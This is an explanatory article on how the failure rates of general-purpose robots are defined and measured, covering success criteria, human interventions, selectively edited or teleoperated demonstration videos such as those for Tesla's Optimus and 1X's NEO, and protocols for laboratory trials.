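# Measuring the real-world reliability of general-purpose robots

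## What a robot's failure rate is

A general-purpose robot is a machine meant to do many physical tasks, such as folding laundry, clearing a table or packing parcels, in places that weren't built around it. Industrial robots have mostly repeated a narrow set of motions on assembly lines. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes a gradual shift from assembly lines to homes, offices and shops, and argues that a robot can only work there on its own if its physical interaction is reliable. The usual measure of reliability is the failure rate, which is the share of attempts that fail or the number of failures per hour of work. This is close to a simple count for a machine doing one job in one place, but for a robot meant to work almost anywhere, it depends on several choices that people often leave unstated.

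### Policies and generalist policies

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns its sensor readings and instructions into movements. It is usually a neural network that learns from demonstrations, many of which people record by controlling the robot themselves (teleoperation). Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The input oₜ is the information the robot has at time t: camera images, an instruction in words, and readings of its own joints. Aₜ is a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, and the policy gives a probability distribution over such chunks. The robot carries out a chunk, takes new readings and repeats the cycle many times in a single task. Because the policy's output is a distribution, and because objects slide and tip a little differently each time, a robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next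 from the same starting scene.

A *generalist policy* is meant to do many tasks with many objects in many places, whereas some policies learn only one task in one setting. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, identifies generalist policies mainly with *vision-language-action models*. Engineers build such a model by taking a vision-language model, which is a network trained on images and text from the web, and training it further to output robot actions, so that what it learned about objects such as mugs and sinks carries over to handling them. Google DeepMind introduced the term with RT-2 in 2023. Two later models from the company Physical Intelligence appear repeatedly in research on reliability. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, and π0.5 cleaned homes that were not in its training data.

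By late 2026, a robot's policy could be a general-purpose model instead of one built for robots. The question of how often the robot fails is the same for both. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller, notes that frontier models can issue actions directly from a robot's observations, though their reliability is uneven across tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a contest of simulated chores, used an agent built on the same model for 14 of the tasks, and the agent could solve some that the entry's trained policy could not. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company had moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general models started running robots.

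### The failure rate as an average

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) write in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* that it is often unclear how general robot manipulation policies are, because each research group picks its own test conditions. A robot's failure rate is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, start from a probability distribution D over the situations a robot might meet. Draw one situation X from D: this mug, at this spot on this table, under this lamp. Run the policy there once and score the outcome Y(X) as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The success rate is the expected value of Y(X) over all such draws, and the failure rate is the remainder:

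failure rate = 1 − E[Y(X)], with X drawn from D

A *trial* is one scored attempt, and the *success criterion* is the rule for scoring it 1 or 0. When D describes actual use, it is the robot's *operating conditions*: the mix of tasks, objects, places, lighting and people it meets, each weighted by how often it occurs. Software engineers have long called this an "operational profile".

A robot's failure rate depends heavily on the weights. A robot that loads a dishwasher might fail on 1% of plates and 20% of wine glasses. In a household where one item in twenty is a wine glass, its failure rate is about 2%. In a bar where half the items are wine glasses, the same robot's failure rate is 10.5%. More trials in the household would make the 2% figure more precise but wouldn't help estimate the rate in the bar.

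Published averages contain weights of this kind, whether or not researchers think of them as operating conditions. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, calculates its overall score by averaging task success within each of six task families and then giving each family equal weight. It also defines a pooled score, which is the share of all trials that succeed. The two scores can differ for the same trials, and neither weighting is based on a record of what people ask robots to do.

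Y(X) can also be a *progress score*, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the task the robot completed. This gives more information per trial, but one minus the average is no longer the failure rate. A robot with a mean progress score of 0.9 might finish nine chores in ten, or it might get nine tenths of the way through every chore and finish none.

### What has to be fixed before the number means anything

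According to Adams's NASA tutorial *What is reliability?*, a reliability statement is complete only when it gives a probability, the item's intended function, a period of time and a set of conditions. The 2015 entry for *reliability* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, allows the period to be in hours, operating cycles or distance, provided the unit is clear. For a robot, the intended function becomes the success criterion and the period becomes the unit of the rate. Anyone reporting a robot's failure rate must also state how they count human help, because there is usually a person close enough to give it.

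**The success criterion.** Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, rescored simulated trials from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, and found that small changes in the success criterion could change the result substantially. In one task the robot puts two mugs on two plates, and the benchmark requires each mug's centre to be within 30 mm horizontally of its plate's centre. π0.5 passed 45 of 50 trials. All five failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, and in each one both mugs were resting on their plates. The failure rate is therefore 10% by the benchmark's rule and 0% by the wording of the instruction.

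The same task also produced an error in the other direction. OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model, had 47 successes, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit let it keep acting for one more second after each. The mugs stayed in place for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one trial, the gripper was still holding the mug when the benchmark recorded a success, and then lifted it off again. Requiring one second of stability would raise the number of failures in 50 trials from 3 to 34. That may be too strict, since the robot could still put a lifted mug back down, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit conclude only that some of the successes were premature. But many evaluations accept momentary success. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on robots that learn by trial and error, counts a brief lift of an object as a success even if the object then falls. That may be adequate for tracking whether training is working,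 but it is a poor guide to whether a robot will leave a cup on the shelf.

The success criterion also includes how many attempts the robot is allowed. *HyperSim* (2026) reports success on the first attempt and success within three attempts separately. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that 90% success with retries is not equivalent to 90% on the first attempt. The difference can be large. If attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 54% of them would reach 90% within three tries.

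A robot's failure rate depends on how much human help is allowed. An *intervention* is any human action that rescues, corrects or resets a robot during supposedly autonomous work. Suppose a robot finishes 100 chores, but in 12 of them somebody frees a jammed gripper or picks up a dropped object. Its failure rate is 0% if help is allowed and 12% if it is not. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* describes less visible help, such as a trained engineer who keeps restarting the system or an operator who rewords instructions after the robot misreads them. Unless someone logs this help, tasks that depended on it will count as the robot's own successes.

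A robot's failure rate depends on the unit used. *Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) reports a test in which a humanoid robot did a logistics job for an hour. The company counted an intervention whenever the robot exceeded a time limit or an operator stopped it. The robot succeeded in 82.7% of its attempts, completed 124 tasks per hour, and went an average of 137.4 seconds between interventions. In that hour, it made about 150 attempts and failed about 26 of them, so its failure rate could be given as either 17% per attempt or 26 per hour.

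The choice of unit can also change how two policies compare. In Tommoro's simulated runs, its own model failed on 21.5% of attempts, less than half the 52.2% for π0.5. The time between interventions improved much less, from 30.5 seconds with π0.5 to 39.2 with Tommoro's model. Tommoro's model completed nearly five times as many tasks per hour, so it had far more chances to fail each minute. Someone paying per parcel would care about the failure rate per attempt, while someone who has to reset the robot would care about the time between interventions.

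### From one step to a chore, and from one attempt to a shift

Two short calculations show how far a good-looking rate can be from what a user experiences.

Suppose a chore has ten steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the chore, the whole chore succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The robot therefore fails at about one chore in ten, even though it gets only one step in a hundred wrong. With fifty steps, the chance of success drops to about 60%.

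Both assumptions affect the result. If the robot notices and repairs half of its errors, each step in effect fails 0.5% of the time and the ten-step chore succeeds about 95% of the time. Dependence between steps can raise or lower the success rate. If all the errors happen in the one kitchen in a hundred that is too dark for any step to work, 99% of chores succeed. But a step that works 99% of the time from a tidy start might do worse when it starts from the mess left by the previous step. Tommoro's engineers saw this in early experiments, where models with high single-trial success deteriorated rapidly when they had to repeat a task without a fresh start. Because steps can depend on each other, Gao, Gautam and colleagues state the rule in terms of each stage's chance of success given that the robot has reached it.

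A robot that succeeds on 99% of whole attempts and makes 500 attempts in an eight-hour shift will fail about five times a shift, or roughly once every hour and a half. If the failures are independent, fewer than one shift in a hundred will pass without any. To fail only once every twenty shifts, the robot would need to succeed on 99.99% of attempts. The difference between 99% and 99.99% doesn't show up in most tests, but it determines whether one person can look after a single robot or a whole warehouse of them.

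### Failures that cost time and failures that do harm

The calculation above treats the five failures alike, but dropping a pan of hot oil on the floor is much more serious than dropping a sock beside the basket, which wastes a few seconds. Lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a scale by the software engineer John Musa that sets a target failure rate based on the failure's impact. On this scale, a failure that costs about $1 may happen once an hour. One that costs $1,000 should happen no more than once in a thousand hours, and one that kills one or two people no more than once in a million hours.

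Suppose one in a thousand of the robot's failures breaks something. At five failures a shift, that is one breakage every 200 shifts, or 1,600 hours. By Musa's scale, this rate is acceptable if the broken thing costs $1,000, but about six hundred times too high if the failure kills someone. Measuring a robot's reliability therefore requires at least two failure rates, one for lost time and one for damage or injury, and a good result on the first is weak evidence of a good result on the second.

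A robot can do harm in a trial that counts as a success. In another simulated task from Mensah and Kress-Gazit, the robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, but in 42 of those 49 the contact force on the robot exceeded 140 newtons, a limit they took from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Each time, this happened as a finger pressed the stove's button. Most of the excesses were brief, and the count fell to 15 under a looser rule that allowed short pushes. These are not simulated injuries, since the robot was pressing a button rather than a person's hand, but the benchmark's success label contained no information about force. For such cases, Ando proposes treating safety as a gate, so that no amount of task success can make up for failing it.

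Reliability also differs from capability and speed. *Capability* is whether the robot can do a task at all, and a single genuine success establishes it. Agia contrasts this with reliability, which has to survive open-ended variety, situations unlike the training data, and small errors that build on one another. Kadam and Parsa describe gains in both speed and reliability from RECAP, a method for improving a policy with its own attempts and human corrections. On the hardest of three tasks, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A halved failure rate might mean going from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, which are very different products to a buyer.

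No one can observe the expected value in the formula directly, so it has to be inferred, and each kind of evidence requires a different inference. A demonstration video shows the robot succeeding on an occasion its makers chose, and the viewer has to guess how many attempts they left out. Laboratory trials provide a proper count, but it is usually small enough to need a confidence interval, and the results must then be generalized from the tester's conditions to the user's. Shared physical benchmarks put several policies through the same tasks, which helps rank them, but the results still have to be generalized to other people's chores. Tests that deliberately change the lighting, the objects or the wording of instructions measure how much each change lowers the success rate, but estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often each change occurs in use. Simulation can provide thousands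 of trials, but they are useful only if success in the simulator tracks success in reality. For failures too rare to appear in any practical test, statisticians have to extrapolate, and the answer depends on their assumptions. Deployment records come closest to the actual operating conditions, but they have to be generalized from the recorded sites to the next one, which may have a different amount of human help.

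## Demonstration videos and live shows

A demonstration is a performance of a task that a robot's maker films or stages for an audience. A genuine one shows that the robot can do the task, at least with that hardware and in that setting, but it reveals very little about the failure rate, because a video can leave out failed attempts. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, describes how Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door with a key, as part of a "Robot Olympics" that an outsider had proposed. Success across the company's Olympic tasks averaged about 52%.

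### Choosing the best take

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and its makers film k takes. All k takes fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the makers get at least one clean take with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A robot that succeeds only 30% of the time will give them a clean take within ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Even a robot that succeeds one time in twenty will probably give them one if they are patient:

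| Success rate per attempt | 1 take | 3 takes | 10 takes | 50 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Fifty takes of a two-minute task need less than two hours of filming, plus the time to reset the scene.

By the same arithmetic, a viewer should learn little from the clip. Suppose a viewer thinks a robot is equally likely to have a success rate of 30% or 90%, and then sees the best of ten takes. The weaker robot would produce a clean clip 97% of the time and the stronger one practically always, so the probability that this is the stronger robot rises from 50% to only 51%. If the makers had filmed only one take, it would rise to 75%. The footage could be identical in both cases, and makers rarely publish the number of takes.

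Makers also choose which task to film. If a company tries twenty chores and releases videos of only the three that went best, viewers may mistake the robot's best performance for its typical performance.

An unbroken shot can still leave out earlier failed attempts. Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris (2020), in *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos*, take their examples of bad practice from their own work and that of their collaborators. In one video, a person uses a virtual-reality system to stack cups with a distant robot. The video shows a success in a single continuous shot, with no indication of how many attempts the team needed.

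### Cuts, speed and the prepared scene

Cuts let a video's makers show only the successful parts of an attempt. If a chore has ten steps and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chore works only about 11% of the time. The makers would need nine attempts on average to film a success without cuts. If they can stop the camera, reset the scene and repeat only the step that failed, they need an average of 12 or 13 attempts at single steps, which is little more than one run through the chore. Rosen and colleagues discuss a video of a robot baking cookies in which the camera angle changes many times. Viewers can't tell whether the shots come from one trial or several, or how much footage the editors removed.

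Speeding up the footage hides how slow a robot is and makes hesitation harder to see. In 2012, Travis Deyle complained on the robotics blog Hizook about a video from the University of California, Berkeley, in which a robot folded towels at 50 times real speed. The speed appeared in the title but not on screen. The news site CNET reported that the robot could fold up to 25 towels per minute, although it needed 20 to 25 minutes per towel. Some makers vary the speed within a video. Rivière and Denain estimated that a robot from the company Skild AI was at least three times slower than a person at putting earphones into their case, but the changing playback speed made this hard to judge. Speed affects the failure rate when the success criterion includes a time limit.

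Makers can also arrange the scene to suit the robot. Another Berkeley robot helped assemble a simple IKEA shelf, but Rivière and Denain point out that it handled only one type of plank, that the last plank had purpose-built handles, and that a person did all the screwing. Sometimes the robot relies on equipment outside the frame. Deyle described flying robots at the University of Pennsylvania that were located by 20 infrared cameras around the room, a system costing $20,000 to $50,000. The university's video of robots flying in formation didn't mention the cameras, though the narration in another of its videos did.

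Developers can also prepare more subtly by training the policy on the exact objects in the video. In Physical Intelligence's demonstration with a key, the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain infer that the company had trained it on those particular locks, and they found no evidence that it could open others. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, made a similar point about demonstrations in general in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*. He said a robot may pour a glass of wine, but "can it pour it out of any bottle ..."?

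Preparation therefore limits what viewers could learn even if they knew the number of takes, because the p in the formula is the success rate in the prepared scene. A company could truthfully report 50 successes in 50 takes with one lock, and the robot might still fail on most locks in its customers' houses.

### Who is controlling the robot

*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a NESS blog post that draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, classifies robot control as pre-programmed, autonomous or teleoperated. People can be involved in a demonstration in at least four ways, and each hides a different kind of failure.

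In full teleoperation, a person directs every movement, often with a VR headset and hand controllers. A success shows that the robot's arms, hands and cameras are good enough for the task, but it is no evidence about the policy. In remote rescue, the policy runs until it gets stuck, and a person briefly takes over. The audience sees a finished chore even though the policy fails as often as it would without help. In a third arrangement, a person chooses each action, such as picking up the blue cup, and the policy works out the movements. This tests whether the robot can pick up the cup without dropping it, but not whether it would have chosen the right cup. A scripted motion is a fixed sequence that the robot replays, perhaps with automatic corrections to keep its balance. It may work hundreds of times on the same stage but fail when somebody moves the table.

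These forms can occur together in one show, and the public is poor at recognizing even the first. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed 12 videos each to 9,341 adults in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. The footage of real robots came from Nakajima's employer, the Robotics & AI Institute, so the correct answers were known. Participants who saw the videos without labels judged correctly whether a video included teleoperation 52.4% of the time, which is close to chance. They judged 64.7% of the teleoperated videos correctly but only 44.6% of the others. Many evidently suspected a hidden operator almost regardless of whether there was one.

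### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla's demonstrations of Optimus, its humanoid robot, are the best-known examples of this problem. The company announced the project in August 2021 with a person dancing in a robot costume, which Quartz said fooled nobody. In January 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers noticed an operator's hand slipping into the frame. Musk later wrote on X that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. Within months, other makers were advertising that their robots worked without an operator. Astribot put the words "no teleoperation" in the corner of a video, Sanctuary AI added a slide describing its robot as autonomous, and Figure's co-founder Brett Adcock wrote that a video had "no teleop" and was shot continuously at normal speed.

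Tesla held its "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, where Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Musk told the crowd that "Optimus is not a canned video" (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI). This was accurate, since guests met the robots in person, but his remarks on the webcast didn't mention operators. A few days later, people familiar with the event told Bloomberg that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions, although the robots walked without external control. According to the Bloomberg story, published in The Star as *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand, which left too little time to prepare the software.

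Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but in a video that appears to come from the event, a robot bartender acknowledges that a human is assisting it. Tesla didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg. The investor Gene Munster admitted he had been "fooled", while TechSpot found that many guests did not feel misled, and one wrote that the human control was easy to spot in some of the robots. For estimating a failure rate, the guests' feelings matter less than which work the humans did and which the software did. The event provided some evidence about how well Optimus walked, but almost none about whether its software could serve a drink.

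Tesla gave more information about its later footage, though not always enough. A video released after the event had small notes in the corner, which Gizmodo found easy to miss, showing that parts of it ran at two, eight and ten times normal speed. In October 2025, Musk described a martial arts video as "AI, not tele-operated", and told investors that nobody had been controlling an Optimus that performed kung fu at a film premiere. That December, at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized", an Optimus handing out water knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backward. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reported speculation that the gesture came from an operator removing a VR headset. No one has established this, and Tesla did not immediately respond to questions.

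### 1X's NEO

The company 1X opened orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, in October 2025. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tested it in the video *I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Was Wild*. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that NEO performed none of the tasks in Stern's test autonomously. A 1X employee controlled it with a headset from another room, which the *Journal*'s video disclosed. DroneXL (2025) described 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as candid about the remote operators during the test.

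The launch video was a separate production, and 1X labelled two of its scenes as autonomous, one in which NEO answered the door and one in which it put away dishes. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a short film with published notes, reproduces the exchange that followed between the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee and Børnich. Brownlee pointed out the two labels while telling viewers that all of NEO's work in the *Journal*'s test was teleoperated. Børnich replied the same day that everything the launch video presented as AI was "100% autonomous", and that 1X had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work.

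If Børnich is right, DroneXL went too far in reporting that every task needed a remote operator. Even so, two scenes in a launch video show only that NEO had done each task at least once. A buyer would want to know how often it could put away the dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen. By October 2026, 1X's website described NEO as autonomous "by default", with company staff available to guide it through chores it didn't know. The robot may well have improved in the year after the video, but neither that description nor the video gives a success rate.

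### Shows and launches in 2026

In June 2026, Qualia, a Swedish startup that works with Google DeepMind, released a polished film of what appeared to be a humanoid robot walking into a modern kitchen and washing dishes. When a user of X asked what the robot was, Qualia's founder, Fabian Kerj, replied that it wasn't real and that the company builds training infrastructure, not hardware. He added that the film had got people's attention. Spider's Web's *Pokazali "robota" przyszłości. Bardzo szybko musieli się tłumaczyć* (2026) reported that the performer was a person in costume. The film therefore didn't show that a robot could do the task even once, which is the minimum a demonstration normally establishes.

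In February, Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, staged a martial arts performance at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing, with humanoids and people moving in close synchrony. A live routine like this is difficult and allows no retakes, so it is good evidence of the robots' balance and timing. But it is poor evidence of how well they would do chores, because every movement is planned in advance.

On 21 October, Unitree unveiled another humanoid, the H2-X, with a video of it kicking in a car door, lifting the front of a vehicle and flipping after a jump from a platform about four metres high. The next day, during a kung fu demonstration at a conference in Hangzhou, an H2-X failed a side flip and lost part of a leg. Unitree had not commented publicly when Global Times published *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), and it did not reply to the newspaper.

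The accident doesn't prove that the video was misleading or that the robot usually falls. The two stunts were different, and even a robot that lands nine flips in ten will sometimes fail in a live show. The live attempt was more informative than the video mainly because Unitree couldn't reshoot it.

### Labels and disclosure rules

Token Runner checked ten videos by six robot makers on 28 October 2026 to see whether the video or the maker's own page stated that the robot was acting autonomously:

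| Label | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 3 | Figure (3) |
| Partly labelled | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Not stated | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1 | 1X |

The sample is too small and uneven to estimate how common labels are across the industry. All three fully labelled videos came from one company, and Unitree had labelled a different video "Fully Autonomous" the previous month. None of the videos had a label disclosing an operator, but that isn't evidence of concealment, since some or all of them may have had no operator.

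A video can also be truthfully labelled autonomous even if the robot often fails. Figure, the most consistent labeller in the count, reported in September 2026 that its newest model had a 56% success rate across 30 homes it had never seen, compared with 9% without a new form of pretraining. Figure counted any attempt that needed human intervention for safety as a failure.

Roboticists have been proposing disclosure rules for more than a decade. In a 2012 post, Deyle called for on-screen text stating the playback speed and whether the robot was teleoperated, scripted or autonomous. One commenter replied that Willow Garage, a robotics laboratory, already required its staff to display speed and teleoperation in every frame. Others objected that a phrase like "external camera localization" would mean nothing to most viewers. Rosen and colleagues go further in their checklist, asking makers to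 keep recordings of all trials, state how many it took to get the success in the video, mark cuts between trials, and identify supporting systems such as motion capture. In *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, guidance for the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, Ackerman asks researchers to disclose any assistance in the video itself, because viewers may never see the description. Ackerman also likes videos to end with about 15 seconds of things going wrong.

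These rules are voluntary, and Nakajima's experiment suggests that labels alone will not correct the public's impressions. A comparison group watched videos with text that disclosed any teleoperation or computer-generated imagery and explained how to recognize it. The labels raised accuracy at judging whether robots were teleoperated by only 2.9 percentage points, to roughly 55%, and all of the improvement came from the teleoperated videos. Labels also improved people's judgments of what the robots could do, and a small benefit remained when participants later watched videos without labels. Still, many participants must have overlooked or disbelieved the labels. Labels are probably more useful to journalists, buyers and other researchers, who have a reason to look for them.

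Regulators have acted over concealed human labour, though the clearest American cases concern software, not robots. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system. The company had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to intervene in the vast majority of orders. That April, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that the founder had told investors that purchases were automated when contractors were completing them by hand. Both cases concerned statements to investors, and Nakajima lists company investor presentations among the places where robot videos circulate.

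### What demonstrations are good for

Demonstrations are still useful because one genuine success can refute a claim that something is impossible, long before anyone has the money or the robots for a large trial. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of the Robot Olympics admits that he underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without one. A success rate of 52% is still enough to show that this is possible.

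Openly declared teleoperation can also show what a robot's hardware is capable of. If a skilled person can clean a kitchen through the robot's cameras and hands, the hardware isn't what prevents the robot from doing it alone, but if the person can't, better software may not be enough. A company that shows teleoperation may also just be showing how it collects training data. A teleoperated video of PR1, an early Stanford robot, demonstrated excellent hardware, but Deyle complained that viewers without inside knowledge would think the software was years ahead of where it was.

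A robot maker who wants a video to count as evidence of reliability can do several inexpensive things. Labeling the robot's autonomy, including any rescues and high-level commands by people, lets viewers know how much of the success is the robot's own. Uncut footage at normal speed rules out picking the best take of each step and shows how long the robot hesitates. Figure's hour-long uncut video of parcel sorting, for instance, was enough for Rivière and Denain to judge the robot's speed and errors. Letting a visitor choose the objects after training has finished makes it harder to train the robot for the exact scene.

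The most useful addition to a demonstration video is the number of takes, along with a rule set in advance for when filming stops. Without such a rule, a team can keep filming until its success rate looks good. If a company commits to ten takes and reports that seven succeeded, viewers know how many failed and can treat the video as a record of a small laboratory trial.

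## How laboratory trials are run and scored

A series of laboratory trials gives a success rate that includes the failures a demonstration video can leave out. But the decisions people make at every stage of the test can unintentionally raise or lower this rate. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) sets out a protocol for limiting such biases in tests on physical robots.

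In one example, a robot had to pick up an energy bar and place it on a wooden tray. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, or 65%, and policy B succeeded in 14. Researchers produce most published success rates through the same stages as that 65%, though often with fewer precautions.

### Writing the success criterion

The researchers counted a trial as a success if it ended with the energy bar on the tray and the tray on the table. They stated that collisions with other objects didn't count as failures, so the 65% figure doesn't account for them.

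When a success criterion is vague, a scorer's hopes can affect the result. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two thought it had failed and the third thought it had succeeded. The criterion "pours the ice into the sink" leaves unclear whether tipping the cup over counts as failure, so the researchers recommend also requiring the robot to put the cup back without tipping it over.

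Kress-Gazit and colleagues want the success criterion written before the first trial, because a team that writes it after seeing some trials can word it to count its own near misses as successes. They also want the designer of the behavior to write the criterion and someone else to score the trials, because a scorer who can't rely on the writer's intentions is more likely to notice a gap in the wording.

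### Starting positions and resets

In the energy bar test, each policy got two trials from each of the same ten starting arrangements, which were similar to those in the training data. A test of T-shirt folding shows why policies should be compared from the same arrangements. The team ran two policies five times from each of five arrangements, and one succeeded in 72% of trials and the other in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had been given mostly easy arrangements and the other mostly hard ones, the team might have concluded that one was far better. Even when the comparison is fair, the success rates give all five arrangements equal weight, and a household may not leave its shirts in each of them equally often.

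Someone also has to put the objects back after every trial. In tests for *RoboChallenge* (2025), a large evaluation of policies on real robots, the success rate could range from 0% to 100% with the same props, task and model. When the organizers had three groups of people test the same policies, some testers moved the objects to positions that looked random but depended on how earlier trials had gone, and the robot's results improved. Experienced testers tried harder to be fair, but people find it hard to reproduce the same spread of positions.

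To deal with this, both teams have the operator compare the live camera view with a photograph of the intended scene and move the objects until the two match. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise against using the people who recorded the training demonstrations as testers, since they know which arrangements suit the robot.

Matching the scene can also expose unplanned changes. After their laboratory was reorganized, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested a shirt-folding policy from four of its old starting arrangements. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from those arrangements, but it failed all 8 new ones. Because the shirts were in the same places, the researchers suspected that something else in the surroundings had changed. This is worrying for ordinary use because people often rearrange their rooms.

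Stricter control of trial conditions makes a comparison fairer but narrows the range of conditions to which the success rate applies. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) kept the overhead lighting constant and used a white tabletop in all physical trials of four policies. This removed visual distractions that could have favored one policy by accident, but a robot would meet such distractions in a kitchen.

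### Running the trials

An operator who knows which policy is running may give the one they prefer a slightly better setup or a little more time. In the energy bar test, the operator didn't know which policy was running and hadn't helped train either one. The team also alternated between the policies in each session, running 12 trials of each on one day and 8 of each four days later. If it had run all of A's trials on the first day and all of B's on the second, a change in sunlight could have looked like a difference between the policies.

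### Recording the result

A 65% success rate could mean 13 successes in 20 trials or 130 in 200, and the larger sample is much stronger evidence. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend publishing the raw counts, the dates of the trials, the starting arrangements and a description of the failures. In the energy bar test, the failures were more informative than the success rates. In six of its seven failures, policy A failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. Policy B picked up the bar in all 20 trials, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

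A *rubric* records this kind of detail as a list of yes-or-no questions about the steps of a task. In another test, a two-armed robot had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate:

| Step | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up both spatulas | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Picked up the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
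| Completed the whole task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

Policy C failed in 19 trials (83%), each of which would have left a customer without a pancake. In 18 of them, it flipped the pancake but couldn't pick it up, so an engineer would know which step to fix.

Researchers often turn a rubric into a progress score by dividing the number of completed steps by the total. The score depends on how the rubric divides the task, since splitting one easy step into three triples its weight. Progress scores also don't measure how the robot did the work. Evaluators for *RoboArena* (2025), a shared test of generalist policies, score partial success and also say which of two policies they prefer. In one pair of trials with equal scores, the evaluator preferred the policy that moved decisively, because the other had solved the task by chance after several attempts.

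### The Toyota Research Institute study

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute applied these methods on a much larger scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). "Large behavior model" is their name for a policy trained on many tasks, in this case with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. To find out whether this broad training helps a robot with individual tasks, they compared a policy trained from scratch on each task alone with a large behavior model given extra training on that task. On the simpler tasks, they also tested the large model without the extra training.

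The study included 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Each policy had 50 real trials per task and condition, and normally 200 in simulation. The researchers ran the real trials in bundles, trying every policy once, in random order, from the same starting arrangement. The operator used an image overlay to reset the scene after each trial, and didn't know which policy was running. Three of the real tasks were short, such as turning a mug the right way up. The other five were long, and included fitting a rotor to a bicycle wheel and coring and slicing an apple, which could take three minutes.

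Policies trained broadly and then trained further on the task performed best overall, both in familiar conditions and when the researchers changed the objects, the robot station or the appearance of the simulated scene. They needed only a fifth to a third as much task-specific data to match policies trained from scratch on a single task. In simulation, they beat the single-task policies by a statistically clear margin on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. Without the extra training, the large, broadly trained model did not consistently beat the single-task policies.

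Many of these differences were detectable only because the study had more trials than usual. Barreiros and colleagues warn of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". They trained each policy only once, though, so their statistics don't show how much the results would vary between training runs on the same data. After the real-world trials, they found a coding error that had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the trials would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect in a smaller simulated test. It made little difference under normal conditions, but the corrected model did better under changed ones.

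The study is better evidence about which training method works best than about how often a robot fails. Barreiros and colleagues aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, because differences between policies are easiest to see there. They also avoided changes to the scene that would have made most trials fail. They say the absolute success rates can easily rise or fall with the difficulty of the task.

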